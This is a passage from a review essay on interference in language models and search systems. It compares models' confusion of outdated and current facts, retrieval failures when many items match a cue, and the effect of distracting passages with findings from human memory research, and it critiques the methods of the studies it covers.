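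6. Withholding retrieval helps, but it costs misses. A system that skips retrieval when the model already has what it needs should make fewer errors from irrelevant memories, and it should sometimes miss a memory that would have helped. The first half fails if accuracy is no better than with constant retrieval. The second fails if a system can become steadily more reluctant to retrieve, using the same information, without missing more of the memories it needs.

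## Do language models confuse current facts with outdated ones in their context?

Language models confuse current facts with outdated ones when a fact has changed many times, although the best recent models get the simple cases right. The main evidence comes from Wang and Sun (2025). *Unable to Forget* turns the classic proactive interference experiment into a test for language models. A very small version might read "visual art: Braque; landform: moraine; visual art: Pollock; landform: valley; visual art: seascape; landform: dune". The model has to give the latest value of each key, so the right answers are "seascape" and "dune".

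The full test has 46 keys, each with 3 to 400 values. Wang and Sun shuffled the keys together so that none appeared twice in a row, then asked for the latest value of every key. With 400 values per key, 18,354 of the 18,400 pairs are out of date. Each key is a cue, and its old values compete with the latest one. All the right answers are in the context, so the errors can't come from a search that failed to find them.

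Wang and Sun tested more than 30 models, from 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to over 600 billion. In all of them, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b · ln(n)

Here n is the number of updates per key, and a and b differ between models. Each doubling of n lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 3 updates to 400 takes about seven doublings, so a model that starts at 100% and loses 14 points per doubling ends close to zero. Nearly all the medium-sized models reached zero by 400 updates, while the largest ones stayed fairly accurate.

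The equal loss in accuracy per doubling loosely resembles the fan effect. The human rule concerns the strength of a memory, and the matching human data are measured in d′ rather than percentages. A steady fall in d′ would reduce accuracy less near 100% and near zero than in between.

With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. With more updates, they came from further back. At the highest counts, many came from the first few updates, and a growing share had never appeared in the stream. A model choosing pairs at random would pick the right key only about 2% of the time (1 in 46), so the errors clearly favored that key's old values.

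The straight-line decline in accuracy depends on shuffling the updates across keys. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in order, without interleaving the keys, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero. Larger models in the same family handled more updates before the drop. Both arrangements have the same number of old values per key, so that number alone can't explain the difference.

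Wang and Sun gave each model an interference endurance score, the area under the curve when accuracy is plotted against the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Among 30 models, size predicted the score (p = 0.005), but the length of the context window, the most text a model can take in, did not (p = 0.89). Size and context length together explained only 26% of the variation in scores. The models' design may explain some of the rest. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, often did no better than much smaller models that use all of theirs.

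### Old values or too many keys?

More updates also make the stream longer, and length alone might reduce accuracy. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 keys with either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to track and report. Accuracy again fell with the logarithm, this time of the number of tracked keys. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with 46, on streams of the same length.

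This rules out length as the cause, but the number of old values per key didn't change either. Maverick had at least 124 outdated values for each of its two keys and still got nearly all the answers right. It failed when it had to report 44 more keys, which looks more like a limit on how many things a model can track at once than interference from old values.

Wang and Sun argue that both use up a single limited capacity, like human working memory. They point out that accuracy also falls when the values get longer. With 20 updates per key, lengthening the values from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40%. But a ten-word value also gives the model ten chances to make a mistake. If it copies each word correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole value right only 35% of the time, so this drop could easily have a different cause even though the curves look similar.

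A companion experiment fits cue overload better. Its stream contained only the keys that the model had to report. Two keys with 125 updates each make 250 pairs, compared with 5,750 when the other 44 keys are present. Accuracy was much the same in both cases, so adding thousands of pairs that didn't match the cue did little harm.

Old values reduce accuracy even when a model has only one attribute to track. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) gave three small models a series of changes to one attribute of one person, such as a mood or an occupation, and asked for the latest. Qwen2.5-7B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32 values, but only 81% of the time with 64. Mistral-7B's accuracy was down to 44% with 16 values, and Phi-3.5-mini's to 62% with eight. Storing Qwen's parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory, lowered its accuracy with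 64 values from 81% to 68%.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test in *When Context Changes*. They wrote long dialogues in which one field of a record, such as the storage bin for an item, had 256 old values before its current one. GPT-4o gave the current value in 3 of 36 dialogues and an old one in 31. A second version was about as long and had just as many updates, but they belonged to a different record and so no longer matched the cue. GPT-4o got all 36 of these right. Watkins and Watkins had found the same effect in people when they changed the category of the later words.

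The number of changes a model can handle depends heavily on the format. Guo, Fang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B short prompts that reassigned a variable several times among unrelated lines. With eight old values, the model got 51% right in 20-line prompts and 38% in 80-line prompts, although it was nearly perfect at the same lengths when the variable had only one value. The same model handled 32 values almost perfectly in Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's test. Guo, Fang and colleagues used numbers instead of words and put other lines between the values, but it isn't clear which difference mattered.

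Of Qwen's 333 wrong answers in these short prompts, 331 were old values of the right variable. When there were eight old values, Qwen returned the most recent of them in 44% of such errors, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

### Telling a model to forget

People can partly forget on request, as Muther's subjects did with half of a list. Wang and Sun tried similar instructions on models. Late in the stream, they inserted a request to forget all previous updates to a key, a request to pay close attention to what followed, or an announcement that a new session was starting. None of these helped much. At 100 updates per key, the request to forget improved accuracy by less than ten points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. It also shifted the models' wrong answers toward values from just before the request, which they had been told to forget.

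In another variant, Wang and Sun had the models first work out where in the text the answers would be. The models correctly stated that the answers were at the end but did no better than before, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain their errors.

Wang and Sun did improve performance by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant gives made-up answers, and the user starts a new task with the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. Since the break came 120 updates before the end of the stream, only two or three updates per key followed it on average. If the model had ignored everything before the break, it should have done as well as it does with two or three updates per key, so the old values still had a good deal of influence. The trick also has a drawback, because a user may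 later want to know an earlier value.

Even a reminder that a value is out of date can lead a model to use that value. In one set of dialogues by Guo, Fang and colleagues, a user changes a preferred learning style from "visual" to "reading" and later mentions that "visual" no longer applies. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 14.8% of the time when this reminder came long before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came just before. Repeating the old value probably makes it easier to retrieve, even when the user says it no longer applies. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either case, so the problem may mainly affect small models.

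Wang and Sun contrast this with human recall, which they say levels off as old values accumulate because people actively remove outdated pairings. (Xie, in *Learning to Forget* (2026), has tried to build such a removal step into a tiny model.) Wang and Sun tested no people themselves, and relied on an experiment by Oberauer and Vockenberg that had a handful of items and at most 20 replacements. Someone who heard 18,400 pairs read aloud would surely do very badly, while someone with the list on paper could find each answer by reading backwards from the end and would make few mistakes. A model's situation is somewhere between the two, since the whole text stays in its context but it has to find the right value through attention. The comparison with people is therefore less informative than the comparison between models.

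### First values against last values

In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used nearly the same material to compare proactive with retroactive interference. They gave 39 models a starting value for each of 46 categories, followed by 3 to 300 updates per category. They then asked either for the last values, to test whether older values interfere (proactive), or for the first values, to test whether newer ones do (retroactive). They report separate averages for the six reasoning models, which by default work through a problem at length before answering, and the other 33.

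| Updates per category | 3 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value, other models | 92.8% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 69.1% | 38.9% | 15.7% |
| Last value, other models | 93.5% | 69.4% | 53.6% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 3.4% |
| First value, reasoning models | 100% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 94.1% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| Last value, reasoning models | 99.6% | 59.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All 39 models did better overall on first values than on last values. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each curve with an endurance score of up to about 188, similar to Wang and Sun's score. The average gap between a model's two scores was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (d = 1.73), which is a very large effect by the usual standards. The gap varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on last values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

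The design probably accounts for some of this. The first values come in their own block before any updates, so they are easy to tell apart from the rest, while the last values are scattered among thousands of similar lines. More worryingly, the prompt for first values opens with a statement that the model will have to recall the initial values, and Chattaraj and Raj describe the other prompt as identical except for the final question. If that is literally true, they told the models to remember the first values and then asked for the last ones.

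Such an instruction could explain why o1 fell from 100% at three updates to zero at ten, which doesn't look like gradual interference. It might also explain which wrong values the models returned. In this experiment, the old values came mostly from early in the stream, even with only three updates, whereas Wang and Sun found that models returned recent values at that stage, as did Guo, Fang and colleagues in their short prompts.

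The two large studies also disagree about whether a model's size is linked to its resistance to proactive interference. Wang and Sun found a significant link. Chattaraj and Raj did not (size explained 6% of the variation), though they found that larger models resisted retroactive interference better (49%). Wang and Sun's result on proactive interference is probably more reliable, because they used only open models, whose sizes are public. Chattaraj and Raj had to rely on estimates for models like GPT-5 and Claude.

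Chattaraj and Raj sorted the errors by type. On questions about last values, 56% of the 9,753 errors were other values from the right category, and 43% were missing answers. Values from other categories and invented values each made up less than 1%. On questions about first values, 51% of the errors were missing answers and 46% were wrong values from the right category. Invented values were again rare, unlike in Wang and Sun's hardest tests.

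The models' responses rarely expressed uncertainty. Only 8.6% of the responses that gave no last value contained an explicit refusal, such as a statement that the text didn't determine the answer. These refusals made up less than 4% of all errors about last values, and there were none for first values. A user who gets an outdated address from a model will therefore usually have no sign that it is outdated.

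According to Chattaraj and Raj, the results reverse the human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories more than the other way round. But the pattern in people depends on when they are tested. In Underwood's 1948 experiment, the newer answers had lost their advantage after two days. His 1957 paper, which Chattaraj and Raj cite for the human pattern, stressed proactive interference, in which old memories disrupt newer ones. So the models differ from people tested soon after learning, but not from human memory in general.

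### Newer reasoning models

In early tests, reasoning models made these errors too, even though they could have written out the updates and read off the last one. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer directly, and only one reasoning model did better than its counterpart. They could test the reasoning models only up to about 100 updates, because beyond that the models ran out of room for their answers. In the later workshop version of *Unable to Forget*, they report the same logarithmic decline with no limit on reasoning. All their experiments ended in May 2025, so they don't cover models released since then.

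Newer models do far better when only one value matters. In the dialogues with 256 old values, GPT-4o got 3 of 36 right, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. The ability to reason at length probably contributed a lot. Allowing GPT-4o a single sentence of reasoning raised its score only to 4.

GPT-5 scored only about 99 out of 188 on last values in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment. But they asked it to report 46 values and classed it as a model without reasoning, while Guo, Fang and colleagues asked for a single value and had its reasoning switched on. Guo, Fang and colleagues didn't test the newer models on 46 keys at once, so the decline Wang and Sun found may well persist in that setting.

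Guo, Fang and colleagues also tested whether outdated facts distort decisions. They gave four reasoning models planning tasks, such as booking a venue and a caterer, in which the requirements changed repeatedly. The models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. They gave no usable answer in the rest, and never made a plan that fitted the old requirements.

The newer models do fail when they must work out the current state from a long chain of changes. In another test, parcels move between 16 slots over 2,048 logged operations, and the model has to name the parcel in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Nine of Opus's attempts ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when given a list of the final contents.

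Guo, Fang and colleagues count this as a failure to use current information in place of old, but a slip in a long calculation seems more likely. All 13 wrong parcels that Opus named had been in the slot before, but a parcel guessed at random would probably have been there too. There were so few parcels and so many moves that almost every parcel must have been in almost every slot at some point. In one case, Opus traced the parcel's path backwards correctly for 210 steps and then misread an operation. At that rate a full trace takes about 280 steps, and a model that gets 99.7% of steps right would finish without a mistake only 43% of the time.

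Irrelevant text seems to contribute to these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong on four trial logs. It got all four right when Guo, Fang and colleagues deleted the operations that didn't affect the answer, and again when they kept those operations but marked them as cancelled. They tried to repeat this on 40 new logs but ran out of credit after 18 answers, all of them correct. The model can skip irrelevant operations that are marked as cancelled. Without the marks, it has to check whether each one affects the slot it is following, and it can make a mistake each time.

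## Do search systems fail when many stored items match the same cue?

Search systems return the wrong item more often when more stored items match the same cue. It is less clear whether they are worse at this than people. Guo and colleagues had people judge sentences like "The lawyer is in the park" and also tested three retrievers on such sentences. Each search used a person's name and counted as correct if the right sentence came first. Each name had 1, 2, 4 or 8 stored facts (its "fan"), with 200 names at each level.

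One retriever was DPR (Karpukhin and colleagues), which compares one vector for the query with one for each text. ColBERTv2 makes a finer comparison by using many vectors per text. HippoRAG, which was inspired by the hippocampus, extracts names and other entities from the texts, links them in a graph, and follows the links from the entities in the query.

Guo and colleagues fitted the same equation to people and retrievers. It carries over the fan rule from ACT-R:

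d′(f) = d′₀ − (α/σ) · ln(f)

Here d′₀ is the discriminability with one fact per name, and the slope α/σ is how much d′ falls for each unit increase in ln(f). With a slope of 0.67, doubling the number of facts per name lowers d′ by 0.67 × ln 2, or about 0.46.

| | Published slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.35–0.47 |
| HippoRAG | 0.44 | 0.37–0.51 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.53 | 0.45–0.61 |
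| DPR | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 |

DPR was slightly more accurate than people at fan 1, at 94.1%, but its accuracy fell more than theirs, to 76.3%, 58.2% and then 44.7% at fan 8. Guo and colleagues claim a difference only between people and DPR, because the interval for people overlaps the other two.

Similar competitors also caused more false alarms. When competitors had little in common with the target (cosine similarity below 0.3), the false alarm rate was 8.2% for people and 12.4% for DPR. When they were very similar to it (above 0.7), the rate was 23.1% for people and 41.3% for DPR.

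### Problems with the comparison

People saw a whole sentence, so they knew both the person and the place, but the retrievers got only a name. If four stored sentences are about the lawyer, the query "lawyer" matches all four equally well. A retriever choosing at random among the sentences about a person would be right 50% of the time at fan 2, 25% at fan 4 and 12.5% at fan 8. DPR did far better than that, so either its queries contained more than a name or the target sentences stood out in some way that Guo and colleagues don't describe.

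A retriever also has to rank the target above every competitor, which gets harder as competitors are added, even if each one is as easy to tell from the target as before. Someone who judges one sentence at a time can get half of them right by guessing, whatever the fan. If the retriever's scores follow bell curves and d′ stays fixed at 1.01, the target beats one competitor 76% of the time, all three competitors 56% of the time and all seven 39% of the time. DPR's reported decline from fan 2 to fan 8 is slightly gentler than that, so it could have happened without any loss of discriminability.

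The published human slope is also too low for the published data. People's d′ fell by 1.17 from fan 1 to fan 4, so the equation gives

1.17 / ln(4) = 0.84

This human slope of 0.84 is about twice the published 0.41. Guo and colleagues' formula for converting d′ to accuracy divides d′ by two, so a misplaced factor of two may explain the difference. A human slope of 0.84 would be steeper than any retriever's in the table, which would reverse the main finding unless the same error affects the retrievers' slopes too.

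Some of the results still hold. DPR got much worse as the fan grew, and similar competitors caused more false alarms in both people and DPR. All three retrievers had the same task, so it is probably informative that DPR lost the most and HippoRAG the least. Guo and colleagues point out that HippoRAG's advantage may come from searching a graph rather than from its resemblance to the hippocampus, and they suggest testing an ordinary graph retriever to find out.

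Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of task that people get. The model read 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then judged whether each of 1,960 pairs was old or new. Half of the test pairs recombined studied objects and locations. The model recognized 97.0% of the studied pairs at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. People in an experiment by Reder and Ross (1983) showed a similar pattern. Their false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, while their hits did not drop consistently.

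GPT-4.1's rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.8 at fan 1 and 2.2 at fan 20, a slope of only 0.2. But d′ didn't fall steadily in between, so the logarithmic rule describes the model poorly. Human slopes vary widely, so there is no single human slope to compare a machine with. In a 1977 experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, people's d′ was 3.92 at fan 1 and 2.45 at fan 2, a slope of 2.1.

### Near-identical facts and large stores

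If cue overload applies to search systems, the number of items that match the cue should matter much more than the size of the store. Zahn and Chana (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They built stores of 10 to 10,000 facts about invented drugs, in which each fact had a unique combination of drug, target and type of measurement. An embedding search passed the five best matches to Claude, which answered every question correctly at every store size.

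They also built a store of only 40 facts, in ten groups of four that were nearly identical, such as trials of one drug that differed in year, phase and result. The search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, while a random choice within the group would have been right 25% of the time. Three other facts that fit the cue were therefore enough to make the search no better than chance, although thousands that didn't fit it had done no harm.

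The second test was stricter, however, because in the large stores the right fact only had to be among the top five, where a whole group of four would fit. Claude might well have picked the right one from those five. When Zahn and Chana put 1,000 easily confused facts directly into its context, it never mixed them up.

The queries for the near-identical facts contained enough information to identify the right one. When the search also gave weight to exact matches with key terms in the query, the right fact ranked first every time. The embeddings hardly reflected the detail that set it apart. A distinguishing cue is usually enough to restore people's recall, but a dense retriever also needs an encoder that preserves the distinction.

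A store can become crowded quickly. In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026), an agent saved new knowledge as it solved problems. The researchers stopped the experiment at the 28th problem because similarity search increasingly missed the newest entries. They compare this to the fan effect, though the store's size and the overlap among its entries grew at the same time.

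Training on hard negatives, the wrong passages that most resemble the right one, might reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues predict that it will lower DPR's slope by more than 0.10, and they would count a reduction of less than 0.05 as evidence against their account.

Related results are mixed. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) describes a small add-on for an embedding model, trained on sets of texts that include a hard negative, which is a text that resembles the correct match but is wrong. The add-on kept all hard negatives out of the top ten results on the kind of text it was trained for.

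Training helped much less in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025). The researchers stored 50,000 short profiles of people and their likes, then searched them with questions such as "Who likes apples?", each of which had two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100. Training one model on similar questions raised the share of right profiles that reached its top ten from almost zero to 2.8%.

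### The argument that interference is unavoidable

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) use simulations in *The Geometry of Forgetting* to argue that interference occurs in any store that organizes items by meaning. *The Price of Meaning* (2026), by the same group, adds a mathematical proof.

The proof covers stores that score items by something like the dot product of their embeddings. It assumes that related texts lie close together, that only a limited number of dimensions carry meaning, and that a new item always has some chance of landing near any stored item, however narrowly one defines "near".

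Call that chance p. After n new items, the chance that none has landed near the target is about

e^(−pn)

This approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. Ray Barman and colleagues count a memory as retained only while no competitor has landed near it, so the store eventually loses every memory.

The number of dimensions matters because p, the chance that a new item lands near the target, shrinks roughly as r^d, where r is the radius that counts as near and d is the number of dimensions in which neighbouring items really differ. If r = 0.5 and d = 10, p is about one in a thousand, and after 1,000 new items the target has a 38% chance of still having no competitor nearby. If d = 20, p is about one in a million, and that chance rises to 99.9%.

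The proof therefore shows that interference must occur eventually, but not that it is serious in a store of any practical size, as Ray Barman and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of a lost memory is also strict, because a competitor can land near the target and still score lower, and a system that returns 20 items can still return the target when 19 competitors score higher.

After studying "bed", "rest" and "awake", people often falsely remember that "sleep" was on the list too. Suppose a store scores every word by its dot product with one fixed vector, and the embedding of "sleep" is an average of the embeddings of the studied words. The score for "sleep" is then the same average of their scores, so any cutoff that admits all the studied words also admits "sleep".

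That is correct, but it doesn't apply to a store that compares a test word with each stored word separately, because a studied word then matches itself perfectly. *The Geometry of Forgetting* lists scores for four of its 24 word lists. The studied words scored 1.000 and the words like "sleep" scored between 0.819 and 0.835, so a cutoff of 0.9 would have separated them. Ray Barman and colleagues report that their system falsely accepted 58.3% of such words, close to the 55% typical of people. But they used a cutoff of 0.82, which they chose because it kept out unrelated words.

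### What the simulations found

To measure how much crowding matters, Ray Barman and colleagues stored one sentence from each of 200 Wikipedia articles, using the embedding model BGE-large. They added noise to the embeddings, increasing it with each memory's simulated age, and stored up to 40,000 other sentences from the same articles.

With the embeddings cut to 64 dimensions, the search found 99.0% of the targets with no added sentences and 81.4% with 40,000. Similar sentences did somewhat more harm than unrelated ones. Adding 10,000 from the same articles lowered the rate to 87.8%, while adding 10,000 from other articles lowered it to 91.7%. With all 1,024 dimensions, the search still found 99.8% of the targets among 40,000 added sentences.

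The last result seems reassuring, but Ray Barman and colleagues argue that full-size models are vulnerable too, because their embeddings vary in far fewer dimensions than they nominally have. They measure this effective dimension as

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the embeddings along one direction. If the variance is spread equally over 16 directions and is zero in all others, d_eff is 16. They found values of about 16 for three widely used models, with between 384 and 1,024 nominal dimensions.

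Their own results don't support this explanation. BGE-large and a smaller model called MiniLM both have an effective dimension of about 16, but BGE-large found 99.8% of its targets, while MiniLM found only 26.8% before they added any competitors. Zahn and Chana used the same MiniLM to search 10,000 drug facts, and the search supplied what Claude needed every time. They added no noise and accepted any of the top five results, so the artificial noise in the other study may well have caused most of MiniLM's failures there.

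The measurements of effective dimension are also unstable. *The Price of Meaning* reports 158 for BGE-large using the same formula, and attributes the earlier value to a step that discarded the smaller directions of variance. The paper's preferred estimate is now 10.6, based only on neighbouring items.

Weller and colleagues prove a different limit on embeddings. The number of dimensions limits how many different sets of documents queries can return. For every possible set of 10 documents out of a million to be returnable by some query, with a clear gap in score between those 10 and the rest, the embeddings need at least 52 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 documents, they need at least 3,296.

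But embedding models fail well before they reach such limits. In a version of the profile test with only 46 profiles, Weller and colleagues solved the task in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly. Real embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions still missed some of the right profiles in their top 20. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, too, dense retrievers often perform far worse than their document embeddings would allow. The way models learn to embed text therefore probably limits search more than the number of dimensions does.

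### Ways out and their costs

According to the theorem in *The Price of Meaning*, a store can escape both forgetting and false memories if it stops organizing items by meaning, if it adds an exact record or an outside check, or if its effective dimension grows without limit. Ray Barman and colleagues tried several changes. The forgetting exponent in the table measures how quickly accuracy falls as a memory ages, and is about 0.5 for people.

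| Change | Effect on interference | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match keywords instead of meaning | No forgetting and no false memories | Agrees with embedding search on only 15.5% of queries |
| Make all the vectors perpendicular | No interference | Finds the nearest related item 0% of the time |
| Merge memories into 2,500 clusters | Forgetting exponent of 0.16 | Accuracy of 92.8%, against 98.8% with 50 clusters |
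| Let a language model read the list | No false memories | Accuracy collapses between 100 and 200 competitors |
| Add empty dimensions | Little or none, according to the authors | Larger vectors |

The exponents are only a rough guide. Ray Barman and colleagues tuned the simulated decay to reproduce the result of their earlier paper. They also report that the exponent fell from 0.83 to 0.31 when they added zero-filled dimensions to the vectors, although adding zeros can't change the similarity between two vectors. The exponent probably fell because the artificial noise spread into the new dimensions, leaving less in the original ones.

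The 15.5% in the first row isn't a good measure of keyword search's drawbacks either, because a keyword search that disagrees with an embedding search may still be right. Weller and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that BM25, a standard keyword method, was nearly perfect at finding people who like apples, but its score fell by almost 90% when they replaced words in the small set of profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Keyword search doesn't recognize similar meanings, so it avoids confusing them but also misses synonyms.

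How much accuracy a language model loses by reading every stored item depends on the model. Ray Barman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 99% with up to 7,000 drug facts in its context. But Zahn and Chana put the cost of one question at $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the context, compared with $0.002 when the system looked up a single fact by its exact key. An exact lookup avoids interference however many facts are stored, but only if the question identifies the key.

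### When the needed memory doesn't match the cue

In all these cases, the target at least resembles the query. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, tested cases where it doesn't. In one example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages have no topic in common. Their benchmark, InMind, has 125 tasks of this kind. Each places the fact in the middle of a long chat history, with 38 more sessions before the question.

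GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the questions correctly when the fact was directly in its context. It answered at most 14.4% correctly when it relied on one of six memory systems, slightly below the 16.0% it reached with a plain embedding search. The systems still had the facts, since the best of them recalled every one when asked directly. But when the questions were indirect, the needed fact reached the model's context in at most 12.0% of tasks.

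Even the low scores probably overstate how much the memory systems helped, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without the stored fact. For example, it can warn about nuts in a recipe without knowing anything about the user. In one setup, the fact reached the context in 0.8% of tasks, yet 9.6% of the answers counted as correct.

Li and colleagues chose cases that are hard for search, discarding 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact obviously matched the question. The results show that this failure can be severe, but not how often it happens. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers and took off no points for unnecessary warnings.

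This failure is the opposite of cue overload. If the macaron request matches the allergy and 499 other memories equally weakly, the rule by Poirier and colleagues gives a 1 in 500 chance of retrieving the allergy, whether each match is 0.1 or 0.01. Discriminability is zero, so no cutoff can separate the allergy from the other memories. The size of the store matters a lot here, much as it did for Tulving and Pearlstone's students who were given blank sheets.

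Searching more times didn't help much. With A-RAG, a system that could search up to 15 times per question, the model still got no more than 7.2% right. To find the allergy, a system has to infer that nuts might matter and then search for a nut allergy. For a question about lilies, which are poisonous to cats, it has to infer that it should check whether the user has a cat.

A much simpler method scored 68.8%. After each session, a model updated a profile of the user, and the whole profile went into the context of every question. This removes the search, but the profile is limited to 200 lines, so the model must choose in advance which facts will matter. The profile also fills the context with distractors, because most of it is irrelevant to any one question.

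## Which irrelevant text harms reasoning most, and by how much?

Irrelevant text does the most harm when it contains a wrong answer to the question or suggests a wrong way of solving it. Unrelated text usually does less harm, and in some tests it hardly changed average accuracy. But even text that clearly isn't an answer can change individual answers and make a model stop reasoning sooner.

### Passages that look relevant

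To measure how distracting a passage is, Amiraz and colleagues give a model a question and one passage that doesn't contain the answer. They tell the model to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE)

If the model would reply "NO-RESPONSE" 10% of the time, the passage scores 0.9. A model that already knows the answer may give that answer regardless of what the passage contains, so Amiraz and colleagues treat the score as a way to rank passages for the same question.

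They then tested whether the score predicts errors when the right passage is also present. On Natural Questions, they gave seven open models the right passage and one distracting passage, and averaged accuracy over both orders of the passages. Distracting passages scoring above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, while those scoring below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a highly distracting passage. Truly misleading passages may do somewhat more harm than this, since some passages probably scored above 0.8 only because the model knew the answer.

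Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passages. Some were on a related topic, like the one about Robert Lincoln's birthday. Others gave an answer that would be right only in a different situation, mentioned a wrong answer and denied it, or suggested a wrong answer in hedged language. The hedged wrong answers were the most distracting on average, and the passages on a related topic were the least.

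Claude wrote a distracting passage saying that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The small model Falcon-3-3B was given this passage along with one that named the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. When asked which film has the song, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the distracting passage was about other Nelson songs in other films. Mentioning a specific wrong answer, even one presented as a mistake, therefore seems to do more harm than sharing a topic with the question.

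For about half of the questions, the most distracting passage was a real one that a search system with a reranker had ranked highly, rather than an invented one. Mostly the same passages distracted the different models, but to different degrees. The *Smokey and the Bandit* passage had a distraction score of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Random text

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) found that only related passages lowered accuracy. Random documents did no harm and sometimes helped when placed in the right position. In later studies, related text is usually more harmful than random text, but results are mixed on whether random text is harmless.

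*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of similar and random documents of the same length. Models received 270 questions about 85 long documents, each question with its source document either alone or among two or four others. These others were either similar to the source or random. The random ones came from the similar documents used for other questions, so both kinds were equally long, at 10 to 40 pages each. This is close to a direct test of the first prediction from human memory research, that similar items do more harm than unrelated ones.

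| Documents in the context | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and two similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding four similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, while adding four random ones lowered it by 1.5, so similarity accounts for about 4.1 points of the drop. The difference between similar and random documents was statistically significant when pooled over both amounts of text (p = 0.016). The other two models show no clear pattern. Each did worse with similar documents in one comparison and better in the other. With 270 questions, a one-point difference is fewer than three answers.

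The effect may be small because Luo and colleagues looked for documents on the same subject, not documents that suggest a wrong answer. Most of their similar documents are probably like Claude's passages on a related topic, which were the least distracting in the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes.) They collected 20 answers to each question with the made-up words and 20 without. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Across all eight models, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain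 of 8.5, so random text can help some models on some tests.

For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the made-up words minus its accuracy without them. The usual average adds up these changes, so gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also average their sizes, ignoring the sign:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

If one question gets 30 points easier and another 30 points harder, the average change is zero but the instability is 30. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points on average, with an instability of 4.6, but it lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

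With only 20 answers per question, some questions will look much worse by luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of these chance swings and subtracted it. They also picked the worst questions using half the answers and measured the loss on the other half. Measured this way, GPT-5.4's loss on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points, so luck doesn't explain the result.

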